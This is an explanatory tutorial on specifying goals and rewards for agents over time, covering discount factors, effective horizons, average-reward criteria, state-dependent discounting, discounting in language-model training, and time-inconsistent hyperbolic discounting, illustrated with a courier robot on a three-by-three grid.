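# Specifying goals and rewards for agents over short and long time horizons

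## What does it mean to give an agent a goal over time?

An artificial agent is a program or machine that chooses actions in an environment, one after another. Its builder has to specify what it should bring about. If the task takes many steps, the builder also has to decide how much a result now counts against a result later, whether the best state to be in changes over time, and whether specifying the final outcome is enough. Two research traditions have formal ways of doing this. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent receives numbers called rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In active inference, a framework from cognitive science and computational neuroscience, the agent has a description of the states it should be in and acts to make that description true.

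The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation the agent faces next, and through that situation all later rewards. An agent that always takes the highest immediate reward can therefore do badly over the whole run. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns a high reward now, but flying off to recharge may save the mission, even though it gives up that immediate reward.

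### A courier on nine tiles

A much smaller task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested their agents on a three-by-three grid. We can picture a courier robot on such a grid, with no obstacles, that starts in the top left tile and has to reach a door in the bottom right one. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, and we assume that a move into a wall leaves it where it is.

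The state is the agent's current situation, here the tile it occupies. An action is one of the four possible moves. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, for example "go right until you meet the wall, then go down". The rule may involve chance, and it may change during the task. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) allows a different rule at every step. (The active inference literature uses "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions, but "plan" is clearer.) A reward is a number the agent receives after a move, and the return is the total reward from a given step onwards. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, after which the robot begins again in the top left. The horizon is the number of steps in the task, here four.

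In symbols, write $S_t$ for the tile the robot occupies after $t$ moves, $A_t$ for the move it makes there, and $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows. An episode is then the sequence $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \dots, R_4, S_4$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return from the start, if every step counts equally, is

$$G_0 = R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4,$$

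and the agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return. "Expected" means averaged over whatever chance there is in the moves or in the policy.

A robot that chooses among four actions on each of four moves has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible plans. Torresan and colleagues point out that only six of them end at the door, those with two moves down and two moves right, in any order. A robot that picked its moves at random would reach the door in about 2.3% of episodes.

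Some tasks have no episodes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that run without interruption in a world that is never reset and where the effects of earlier actions persist. The plain sum of such an agent's rewards can grow without limit, so *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return of a continuing task as a sum in which later rewards count for less.

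In active inference, the designer gives the agent a probability distribution over states instead of a reward, with high probability on the states the agent should bring about. For the courier, that could mean putting nearly all the probability on the door, or giving tiles more probability the nearer they are to the door. The agent predicts which states each plan would lead to and favours plans whose predicted states lie close to this distribution. It also favours plans that would help it learn about its surroundings, and the score that combines both considerations is called expected free energy. The designer has to specify the distribution in advance because, as Torresan and colleagues note, active inference agents in general cannot learn what they ought to do. The designer can use one distribution for the whole episode or a separate one for each step.

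### Weights, clocks and endpoints

A designer who writes "get to the door" for the courier has left several decisions open, and it is easy to run them together. One formula keeps them apart. Suppose the reward at step $t$ depends on the tile the robot has reached, through a function $r_t(s)$, and suppose each step also has a weight $w_t$. The robot should then maximise the expected value of

$$G = w_1 r_1(S_1) + w_2 r_2(S_2) + w_3 r_3(S_3) + w_4 r_4(S_4).$$

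The weights determine how much each future step counts. For example, an agent might be told, "Reach the door, and every further move of delay halves the value of arriving." Here $r(s)$ is 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else, at every step, while the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Shrinking the weight by a constant factor at each step is called discounting. Meinert and colleagues compare it with a hard cutoff, beyond which nothing counts, and with the average reward per step, which treats early and late steps alike. They argue that none of these is neutral, since each reduces the influence of some consequences.

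The subscript on $r_t$ allows the preferred state to change over time. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) defines a reward function of state and action for each time step. Suppose the courier's grid has a shelf in the top right tile, and the goal is "Be at the shelf at step 2 and at the door at step 4." Then $r_2$ is 1 at the shelf, $r_4$ is 1 at the door, and all other rewards are 0. Only one of the 256 plans (right, right, down, down) earns the full return of 2.

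Removing the clock from this specification changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the shelf or the door. If it reaches the shelf at step 2 and continues to the door, it collects 2. If it instead stays at the shelf by repeatedly bumping into the wall beside it, it collects 3 without delivering anything.

Because $w_t$ multiplies $r_t$, one can always fold the weights into the rewards, which may be part of why people confuse weighting with time dependence. But a positive weight scales the reward of every tile at a given step by the same factor, so it cannot change which tile is best at that step. A time-dependent preference can rank the shelf highest at step 2 and the door highest at step 4.

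The remaining decision is whether to specify anything before the end. A designer who specifies only the terminal goal, "Be at the door when the episode ends," sets $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ to zero and lets $r_4$ be 1 at the door. All six successful plans now tie. A similar specification applies one unchanging preference for the door at every step, as Torresan and colleagues do for their agents without intermediate goals. Over four moves the two specifications are equivalent, since the robot cannot reach the door any sooner. Over six moves they differ. Under the every-step version, arriving after four moves and staying put earns 3 while arriving on the last move earns 1, so the robot should arrive as early as it can. Under the end-only version, both plans earn 1.

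These decisions can be combined freely. For example, the shelf-and-door task can also use the halving weights, so that the shelf counts for 1/2 and the door for 1/8.

### Two meanings of "terminal goal"

In reinforcement learning, "terminal" refers to a position in time. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* uses "terminal state" for the last state of an episode. A terminal goal in this sense is the state the agent should be in when the task ends, so the courier's terminal goal is to be at the door.

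Writers on AI safety usually use "terminal" to describe a goal's place in a chain of reasons. The entry *terminal value* on LessWrong, a discussion forum with its own reference pages, defines the term as an ultimate goal or end-in-itself and contrasts it with instrumental values, which are only means. In its example of a student who studies merely for a professional qualification, the job is the terminal value and good grades are an instrument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers "final goals". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. That thesis concerns what an agent is ultimately after, not the last step of a task. "Final end" is a safer name for something wanted for its own sake.

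The door is the courier's terminal goal, but people want the robot to reach it only so that the parcel is delivered. The door need not be a final end for the robot either. According to the same LessWrong entry, the terminal value of an artificial general intelligence with a reward function is to maximise that function. If the same holds for the courier, its final end is the return, and reaching the door is a means of getting it. A final end also need not come last in time. Another LessWrong page, *terminal vs instrumental*, gives the example of enjoying chocolate, which a person can want for its own sake and which may happen midway through the day.

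Usage is even looser in practice. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI alignment, people sometimes call a value terminal only relative to the means that serve it, even though the value itself serves a higher goal. The student's job is arguably such a case, since most people want a job for what it brings.

### How far an agent cares, plans and gets

In the courier's task, the horizon is simply four moves. In a working system, "horizon" can mean how far into the future rewards count, how far ahead the agent plans, or how long a task it can complete, and these can differ.

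The weights in an agent's objective affect how far into the future it cares about outcomes, but how far ahead it plans depends on the computation it does before it acts. The amount of planning it needs depends on how the designer has written the goal. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a grid on which the goal is eight steps away. If the designer grades the states, so that some are preferable to others on the way, an agent can reach the goal by planning as few as four steps ahead, because it can always head for a better state than its current one. If the designer marks only the goal, the agent has to plan all eight steps before it can tell a good move from a bad one.

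An agent can value distant rewards without planning ahead. Many reinforcement learning agents learn a value function, which estimates the return they can expect from each state, and then choose the action that leads to the highest estimate. Bista describes value functions as a way to turn delayed consequences into predictions that an agent can learn. An agent can also plan further ahead than its goal extends. If the courier had a planner that looked four moves ahead but weights of 1, 0, 0, 0, it would correctly foresee its arrival at the door but have no reason to go there.

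The length of task an agent can complete is a measure of its performance. Suppose the courier's wheels slip on one move in five, and a single slip ruins the run. It completes the four-move trip with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If we require at least an even chance of success, its limit is three moves (51%), even though its objective counts the fourth move and its plan includes it. Giving more weight to later rewards would not raise this limit, because the wheels would slip just as often.

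Meinert and colleagues identify a further ability, learning from distant outcomes. When a result comes long after the action that caused it, the agent has to trace the result back to that action. An agent can give full weight to distant consequences and still fail at this, so an objective that covers a long enough period does not guarantee that training will produce an agent that pursues it well.

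### An unwanted route and a trip not taken

Suppose someone has just painted the centre tile and the designer has specified only the terminal goal. Four of the six successful plans cross the centre, but all six earn a return of 1. A robot that picks among them at random therefore ruins the paint in two runs out of three, yet performs perfectly by the designer's written standard. This is a mild instance of Bista's warning that a poorly designed reward can produce behaviour that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong". Torresan and colleagues found the same freedom in active inference agents. Without intermediate goals, their agents did not settle on any one plan, which Torresan and colleagues attribute to a preference distribution that did not require a particular path.

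The shelf-and-door specification would protect the paint by fixing the entire route, since its one best plan runs along the top and right-hand edges. This goes against a rule of thumb in Sutton and Barto's slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should specify what we want to achieve and not how. A penalty for entering the centre tile is less restrictive, since it leaves both routes round the edge open, but the designer has to think of the paint beforehand.

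The other failure comes from the weights. Suppose the starting tile has a charger, where the robot can dock on its first move for a reward of 0.2, ending the episode. Reaching the door is worth 1, but only after the fourth move. Under the halving weights, the door counts for only 0.125, which is less than 0.2, so the robot docks in every episode. It would go to the door if the weights were equal, or if they fell by only a tenth per move, since the door would then count for about 0.73. The robot's knowledge of the grid, its planning and its wheels are the same in all these cases.

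## How does a discount factor trade the near future against the far one?

The courier robot docks at its charger instead of going to the door because each move of delay halves the value of a reward. This multiplier of 0.5 is the discount factor, written $\gamma$ (gamma). The door's reward of 1 comes three moves after the charger's 0.2, so the robot should go to the door only if $\gamma^3$ is greater than 0.2, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.585.

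For a task of any length, the discounted return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-1} R_{t+k}.$$

The next reward keeps its full weight, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and at $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. The same formula can be written recursively as $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which means the return from step $t$ is the next reward plus the discounted return from step $t+1$. Many learning algorithms rely on this recursive form.

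An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this return is 100, the same as the total of 100 undiscounted rewards, so the effective horizon is 100 steps.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Weight left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
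| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. A reward at the horizon keeps more than a third of its weight, and in a steady stream of rewards, more than a third of the total value lies beyond it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a calculation for a safer cutoff. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the rewards after the first $\tau$ steps add at most $\gamma^{\tau} r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 steps for this bound to fall below 1% of the largest possible return.

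The horizon is also measured in steps, not time. Suppose a robot makes one decision a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives it an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 100 seconds. If an engineer upgrades it to ten decisions a second and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, the horizon drops to ten seconds. Keeping the 100-second horizon would require a $\gamma$ of about 0.999.

Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of reward now or 3 units after 20 steps. The later option is worth $3\gamma^{20}$, which is 0.36 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 1.08 at 0.95 and 2.45 at 0.99. The agent prefers to wait when $\gamma$ is above about 0.947, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.94 to 0.95 reverses its choice. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the value of waiting but doesn't change the choice. Delaying both options by the same number of steps doesn't change which one the agent prefers, though it can under other discount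 curves, such as the hyperbolic ones psychologists fit to human choices.

Most problems have several such thresholds. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes an eight-by-eight grid on which an agent moves only up or right and ends its run at one of six cells along the diagonal. The cells give average rewards of 20, 35, 25, 20, 45 and 35, and each is two moves further away than the one before. At $\gamma = 0.8$, an agent that maximises its average discounted reward should head for the second cell. It should head for the first if $\gamma$ is below about 0.756, and for the fifth if $\gamma$ is above about 0.959.

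Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with the general result that the possible discount factors divide into a finite number of intervals, with at least one policy that is optimal throughout each interval. A policy that is optimal for every $\gamma$ from some critical value up to 1 is called "Blackwell optimal". On the diagonal grid, the Blackwell-optimal plan is to go to the fifth cell, and the critical value is 0.959.

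### Cutoffs, discounts and averages

Discounting is one of three common ways to score a long run of rewards. A finite cutoff adds up the first $H$ rewards and drops the rest. The average-reward criterion uses the long-run reward per step,

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value. Meinert and colleagues' warning that none of the three is neutral is easiest to see with a harm that happens once.

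Suppose the courier robot now works forever. A careful plan earns 1 per step. A reckless plan earns 1.01 per step, but at some point the robot smashes something and takes a one-time loss of 1,000.

| Criterion | Careful plan | Reckless plan, loss at step 10 | Reckless plan, loss at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first 100 rewards | 100 | −899 | 101 |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | −812.5 | 100.96 |
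| Average reward per step | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The cutoff counts only the early loss. Discounting shrinks the late loss to about 0.04, and the reckless plan scores higher whenever the smash happens after roughly step 690. Neither loss changes the average, and even a loss of a million wouldn't, because any finite amount divided by an ever-growing number of steps goes to zero.

This is sometimes the right choice, because after 100,000 steps the extra hundredth per step has made up for the loss of 1,000, and the reckless plan collects more from then on. The objection is stronger when nothing makes up for the loss. If both plans earned 1 per step, they would tie on the average, and the robot would have no reason to avoid the smash. Dewanto and Gallagher call the criterion "underselective" in such cases, since it ignores rewards in states that the agent visits only finitely often. It does count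 harms that recur and harms that permanently lower what the agent can earn.

The problem is worst for tasks that end. Once the courier has reached the door, it earns nothing more, so every plan has a long-run average of zero, including the plan of never delivering. Dewanto and Gallagher fix this by including the restart in the model. If the courier spends one step returning to the top left tile after each delivery, a four-move route earns 1 every five steps and a six-move route earns 1 every seven, so the shorter route has the higher average.

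Safety limits can have the same gap. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, considers agents that must keep certain costs below a threshold, and for systems that run indefinitely the requirement is

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[c(s_1,a_1) + \dots + c(s_T,a_T)\right] \le d,$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $d$ is the limit. Agnihotri argues that averages suit such systems better than discounted sums. But a single crash of any finite cost leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so a robot can wreck a warehouse once and still comply. A designer who wants to rule that out needs a limit on each episode or on each step.

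Raising $\gamma$ can make an agent more careful or more reckless. In the courier's case, with the loss at step 10, the robot chooses the reckless plan when $\gamma$ is below about 0.29, because step 10 hardly counts. It chooses the reckless plan again when $\gamma$ is above about 0.99999, because the extra hundredth adds up over more than 100,000 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the average reward, so an agent with $\gamma$ very close to 1 tolerates one-off harms as an agent maximizing average reward does.

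### What does gamma stand for?

The choice of $\gamma$ depends on why it is there, and the literature gives three quite different reasons.

One is that the designer, or the person the agent acts for, really prefers earlier rewards. Economists usually understand the discount factor this way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Koopmans (1960) derived it from two assumptions: a person's preferences depend on how long they have to wait, not on the calendar date, and they prefer an earlier reward to an equal later one. If rewards are sums of money, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is the interest rate per step, about 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a robot, a preference for early reward can reflect the time and energy that a longer route wastes.

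Another reason to discount is that the task may end before later rewards arrive. Suppose that after each step the task ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does, perhaps because someone switches the robot off or its engine fails. The chance that the task is still running after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$. A reward that would come after $k$ steps is therefore worth $\gamma^k$ times its size on average, and the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is then the average number of steps the task lasts. For a courier that breaks down once in every 1,000 moves, $\gamma$ should be 0.999, which one could work out from maintenance records.

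In continuous time, if the risk of termination is a constant $\lambda$ per unit of time, the chance of surviving until time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is exponential discounting (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, 2022). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) concludes that training with a given discount function makes a policy robust to the corresponding risk.

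The last reason for discounting, which is unrelated to the task, is that it makes learning easier. It keeps endless sums of rewards finite and helps algorithms converge. A standard method starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of the next reward and $\gamma$ times the guess for the state that follows. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Reducing an initial error to 1% takes at most 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At $\gamma = 1$, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink. A lower factor also reduces noise, because the estimates depend less on distant rewards, which vary a lot from run to run. Moghimi and colleagues note that pushing $\gamma$ close to 1 can make training unstable for this reason.

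### Tuning the learner can change the goal

Suppose an engineer is training the agent that chooses between 1 unit now and 3 units after 20 steps. The designer set $\gamma$ to 0.99 so that waiting would be worth it. Training is unstable, so the engineer lowers $\gamma$ to 0.9, and the learning curves improve. But the agent now reliably learns to take the 1 unit. If the curves show the discounted return, they won't reveal this change, because taking the 1 unit is the best policy at 0.9.

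Dewanto and Gallagher showed this trade-off by running Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a grid navigation task with a range of discount factors. Factors below a critical value of about 0.83 led to policies with lower average reward, and factors above it slowed learning. The ideal setting would be at or just above the critical value, but they point out that this value is hard to determine even when the designer knows the environment completely, and that it differs between environments of the same family.

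Lowering $\gamma$ can still be the right decision. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that, for several learning methods, reducing the discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages a learner from fitting noise in a small data set. In the paper's experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the data, including how much there was. An agent trained at 0.9 may then do better at a long task than one trained at 0.99, because its estimates are more accurate even though its objective is slightly wrong.

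Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether $\gamma$ is part of the task. If $\gamma$ is the designer's own time preference or a measured risk of termination, it is part of the task, and the trained agent should be judged by that value whatever value the training used. If $\gamma$ is only a training device, the agent should be judged without discounting. Researchers often judge agents this way without saying so. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that the usual performance measure is the undiscounted return over the last episodes, even when the agent was maximising a discounted one. This check is reasonable only if the test episodes are long enough to include the later rewards that the lower $\gamma$ discounted to almost nothing.

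### Discount factors that depend on the state

A constant $\gamma$ fits a risk that is the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher note that it can misdescribe a task in which the chance of termination depends on where the agent is or what it does. Moghimi and colleagues cite White (2017) and Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as work that lets the factor vary with the state. The return then becomes

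$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\, R_{t+2} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,\gamma(S_{t+2})\, R_{t+3} + \dots,$$

so each reward carries the product of the factors of all the states on the way to it.

Suppose the centre tile of the courier's grid is at the top of a staircase, and the robot falls down the stairs on half of its visits to that tile. The designer can set the factor to 0.5 on that tile and 1 everywhere else. The four routes through the centre are then worth 0.5, and the two routes round the edge are worth 1. A constant factor would make all six routes worth $\gamma^3$, because each takes four moves.

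A penalty of 0.5 for entering the centre tile would give the same values in this case. But if the parcel were worth 10, the risk of falling would reduce the expected reward by 5, and the penalty would be ten times too small. A state-dependent discount factor adjusts automatically because it multiplies all later rewards.

The discount factor can also mark the end of a task. If the factor is 0 at the door, rewards from the next delivery do not count towards this one, even if the robot never stops running. Setting it to 1 in a lift lobby would mean that time spent waiting for the lift does not reduce the value of later rewards.

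Letting the factor vary by tile can cause problems. If the robot can circle among tiles with a factor of 1 while collecting rewards, its return can again grow without limit. Also, a low factor repels an agent only if it expects to gain from continuing. If all the rewards ahead are negative, the best place to go is a tile with a factor of 0, so a courier that is penalized for every move and has nothing left to deliver would head for a staircase where it was certain to fall.

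### How do designers set gamma now?

Moghimi and colleagues write that researchers typically treat the discount factor as a fixed or tunable parameter and give little thought to how it affects the learned policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly contrasts economists, who study the factor as a fact about preferences, with reinforcement learning researchers, who often just choose it.

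Language models are an exception, since developers mostly train them without discounting. In reinforcement learning on a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and an episode is one complete response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma$ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. The return stays finite without discounting because every response ends. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives another reason not to discount, which is to avoid penalising long responses relative to short ones.

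With $\gamma$ at 1, another parameter can take over the job of reducing noise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, has to estimate how much better a chosen token was than the model's average choice at that point. It commonly begins with the quantity

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t),$$

where $V$ is a learned estimate of the return from each state and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the current token. This quantity measures how far the latest step beat or fell short of the estimate. PPO then adds up the present and later values, with shrinking weights:

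$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$ The parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count when PPO assigns credit to the current token. If $V$ is exact, later surprises average out to zero, so $\lambda$ affects the noise in the estimate but not its expected value. If $V$ is wrong, a lower $\lambda$ brings in some bias. Lowering $\gamma$, by contrast, changes the return that $V$ is supposed to estimate, and so changes the goal even when $V$ is perfect.

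The evidence on the best $\lambda$ is mixed. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports stable PPO training with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda$ below 1, and unstable training with $\lambda = 1$, though these runs used only four or eight problems. *TPPO* (2026), a method designed to track values more accurately, sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 in its main experiments.

A language model's training objective ends with the response even when $\gamma$ is 1, so anything that happens after the last token counts only if the reward already reflects it.

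Some researchers have brought back discounting to shorten answers, since a factor below 1 makes a correct answer worth less the longer it takes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a finite set of policies, a factor close enough to 1 selects the most accurate policies and, among those, the ones with the shortest successful responses. A factor that is too low can favour a less accurate policy with shorter responses. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting substantially shortened responses while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. They discount only the tokens a model uses for reasoning, not those for formatting or presenting the final answer, so the discount factor depends on the state.

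## Which ways of weighting the future make an agent abandon its own plans?

An agent with a constant discount factor never changes its preference between two rewards when both are delayed equally. Such an agent is time consistent, meaning that if it learns nothing new, it still prefers the plan it made earlier and sticks to it. Many other ways of weighting the future lack this property.

Suppose an agent multiplies any reward that is $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$. If it can have 10 now or 15 one step later, it compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. If it can have 10 at step 5 or 15 at step 6, it compares 10/6, about 1.67, with 15/7, about 2.14, and plans to wait for the 15. But when step 5 arrives, the agent faces the first choice again, so it abandons its plan and takes the 10.

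The preference reverses because the first step of delay halves a reward's value, while the sixth reduces it by only a seventh. With a constant discount factor, the agent would always choose the reward of 15 if the factor were above 2/3 and the reward of 10 if it were below, regardless of how far away the rewards were.

Economists call the curves $1/(1+kt)$ hyperbolic discounting, where $t$ is the delay and a larger $k$ means more impatience. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow.

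Time consistency is easy to confuse with stationarity, which Koopmans assumed in deriving exponential discounting. Preferences are stationary if, at a single moment of choice, delaying two rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one is preferred. They are time-consistent if they don't change as time passes, so someone who on Monday prefers a reward due on Friday to one due on Thursday still prefers it when Thursday comes. An agent that applies the same discount curve at every step, measuring delays from that step, either has both properties or lacks both.

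### Weights tied to delays and weights tied to dates

Lattimore and Hutter credit Strotz (1955) with the result that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. That result assumes that a reward's weight depends only on how far away the reward is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and give the agent a separate list of weights, a discount vector, for each moment of choice. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent, choosing at step $k$, puts on a reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in all environments exactly when, for every $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

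$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^0_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

Each vector must be a positive multiple of the first one over the steps that remain. The agent can care less about everything as it gets older, as long as the weights of future steps relative to each other stay the same.

One direction of the proof is simple, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans. For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent choose between a reward at one step and a reward at a later one, with amounts that make the two equally valuable under the first vector. If a later vector had a different ratio between the weights for those two steps, one reward would be worth more than the other under that vector. A slight change in the amounts could then reverse the ranking of the rewards between the two vectors.

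Strotz's result follows from two equations. If weights depend only on delay, a reward at step $t+1$ has the same weight at step 1 as a reward at step $t$ has at step 0, so $d^1_{t+1} = d^0_t$. Consistency requires $d^1_{t+1} = \alpha_1 d^0_{t+1}$. Together these give $d^0_{t+1} = d^0_t/\alpha_1$, so each weight is the previous one times $\gamma = 1/\alpha_1$, which is exponential discounting.

Weights tied to calendar dates can take any shape without making an agent abandon its plans, because the agent keeps the weights it started with. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 15 at step 6 waits if the weight of step 6 is more than two thirds of the weight of step 5. That condition stays the same as time passes.

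| Weighting | Weight of step 6 relative to step 5, seen from step 0 | The same, seen from step 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | Plans to wait, and waits |
| $1/(1+\text{delay})$ | 0.86 | 0.50 | Plans to wait, then takes the 10 |
| $1/(1+\text{date})$ | 0.86 | 0.86 | Plans to wait, and waits |

The last two agents use the same curve and make the same plan at step 0, but only one of them restarts the curve at every step.

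Dated weights can make an agent more patient as it ages. Under power discounting, the weight of step $t$ is $t^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ above 1, counting steps from 1. One more step of delay costs a lot when the agent is young and very little when it is old, yet the agent never departs from a plan, because its plan already includes the later patience. (Rewards whose size depends on the date are a separate matter from dated weights.)

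### A payout that the agent never collects

Suppose a payout starts at 1 at step 1 and grows by 1 each step until the agent collects it, after which the agent can earn nothing more. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed end date of step 10 waits until then and collects 10. An agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ finds collecting at step 9 or step 10 equally good, so it collects at one of them.

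If the agent's window always covers the current step and the next three, then at step 1 it plans to collect a reward of 4 at step 4. At step 2 the window reaches step 5, so it plans to collect 5 there instead. Each plan is sensible, but the agent keeps postponing and never collects anything.

This can happen even when the payout is bounded. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the payouts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, always below 1, and an agent that looks only two steps ahead still ends up with zero. They call this the worst behaviour that time-inconsistent discounting can cause. A fixed end date prevents it, but the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

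Many working systems, such as chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead, nevertheless use moving windows. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games keep offering something slightly better just beyond the window.

They also prove a bound on regret, which is what the agent loses, measured by its first discount vector, by acting on later ones. The regret is at most the sum of the differences between the vectors used at successive steps, plus the difference between the first vector and the last one that matters. Small errors such as rounding therefore do little harm. The bound is also small for planners that discount exponentially and ignore everything beyond a distant enough cutoff. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a window of 459 steps, it is about 2% of the largest possible return. With a window of ten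 steps, it is too loose to guarantee anything. It also doesn't help an agent with an undiscounted window, because every step adds a new reward at full weight.

### Ignoring the problem, committing, or playing against later selves

When an agent's preferences change over time, it is unclear which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the problem with a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. If the agent weights rewards t steps away by $1/(1+t)$, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it beats staying at home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by going home.

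Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A naive agent makes the best plan at each step and ignores the possibility that it will change its mind. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and does the best it can given those choices. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership.

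Under exponential discounting all three behave optimally, and the distinction disappears.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated agent as a series of players in a game, one for each step, each with its own discount vector. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at the third step. At the start it weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8 and the best plan, 1 then 1 then 3, is worth 9. But at the second step it weights the remaining steps 3 and 1, so it would take the immediate 3. Continuing is therefore worth only 5 to the first player, which should take the 4 instead.

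| Agent | Gym | Lattimore and Hutter's example | Growing payout, two-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Resolute | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 8 | 1 or 2 |

All the values in the table are calculated with the weights the agent had at the start, which favours the resolute agent by construction. Someone who judges by today's preferences might see no reason to defer to last month's.

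The last column lists "1 or 2" because the game approach can allow more than one stable arrangement, which is a weakness. With a two-step window, each player waits if the next one will collect and collects if the next one will wait. Collecting at every odd step is therefore stable, and so is collecting at every even step, but the two arrangements yield different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one stable arrangement exists under fairly general conditions, but they have no general rule for choosing among several, and they take this as another reason to use consistent discounting. The game approach also requires the agent to know in advance exactly how its weights will change.

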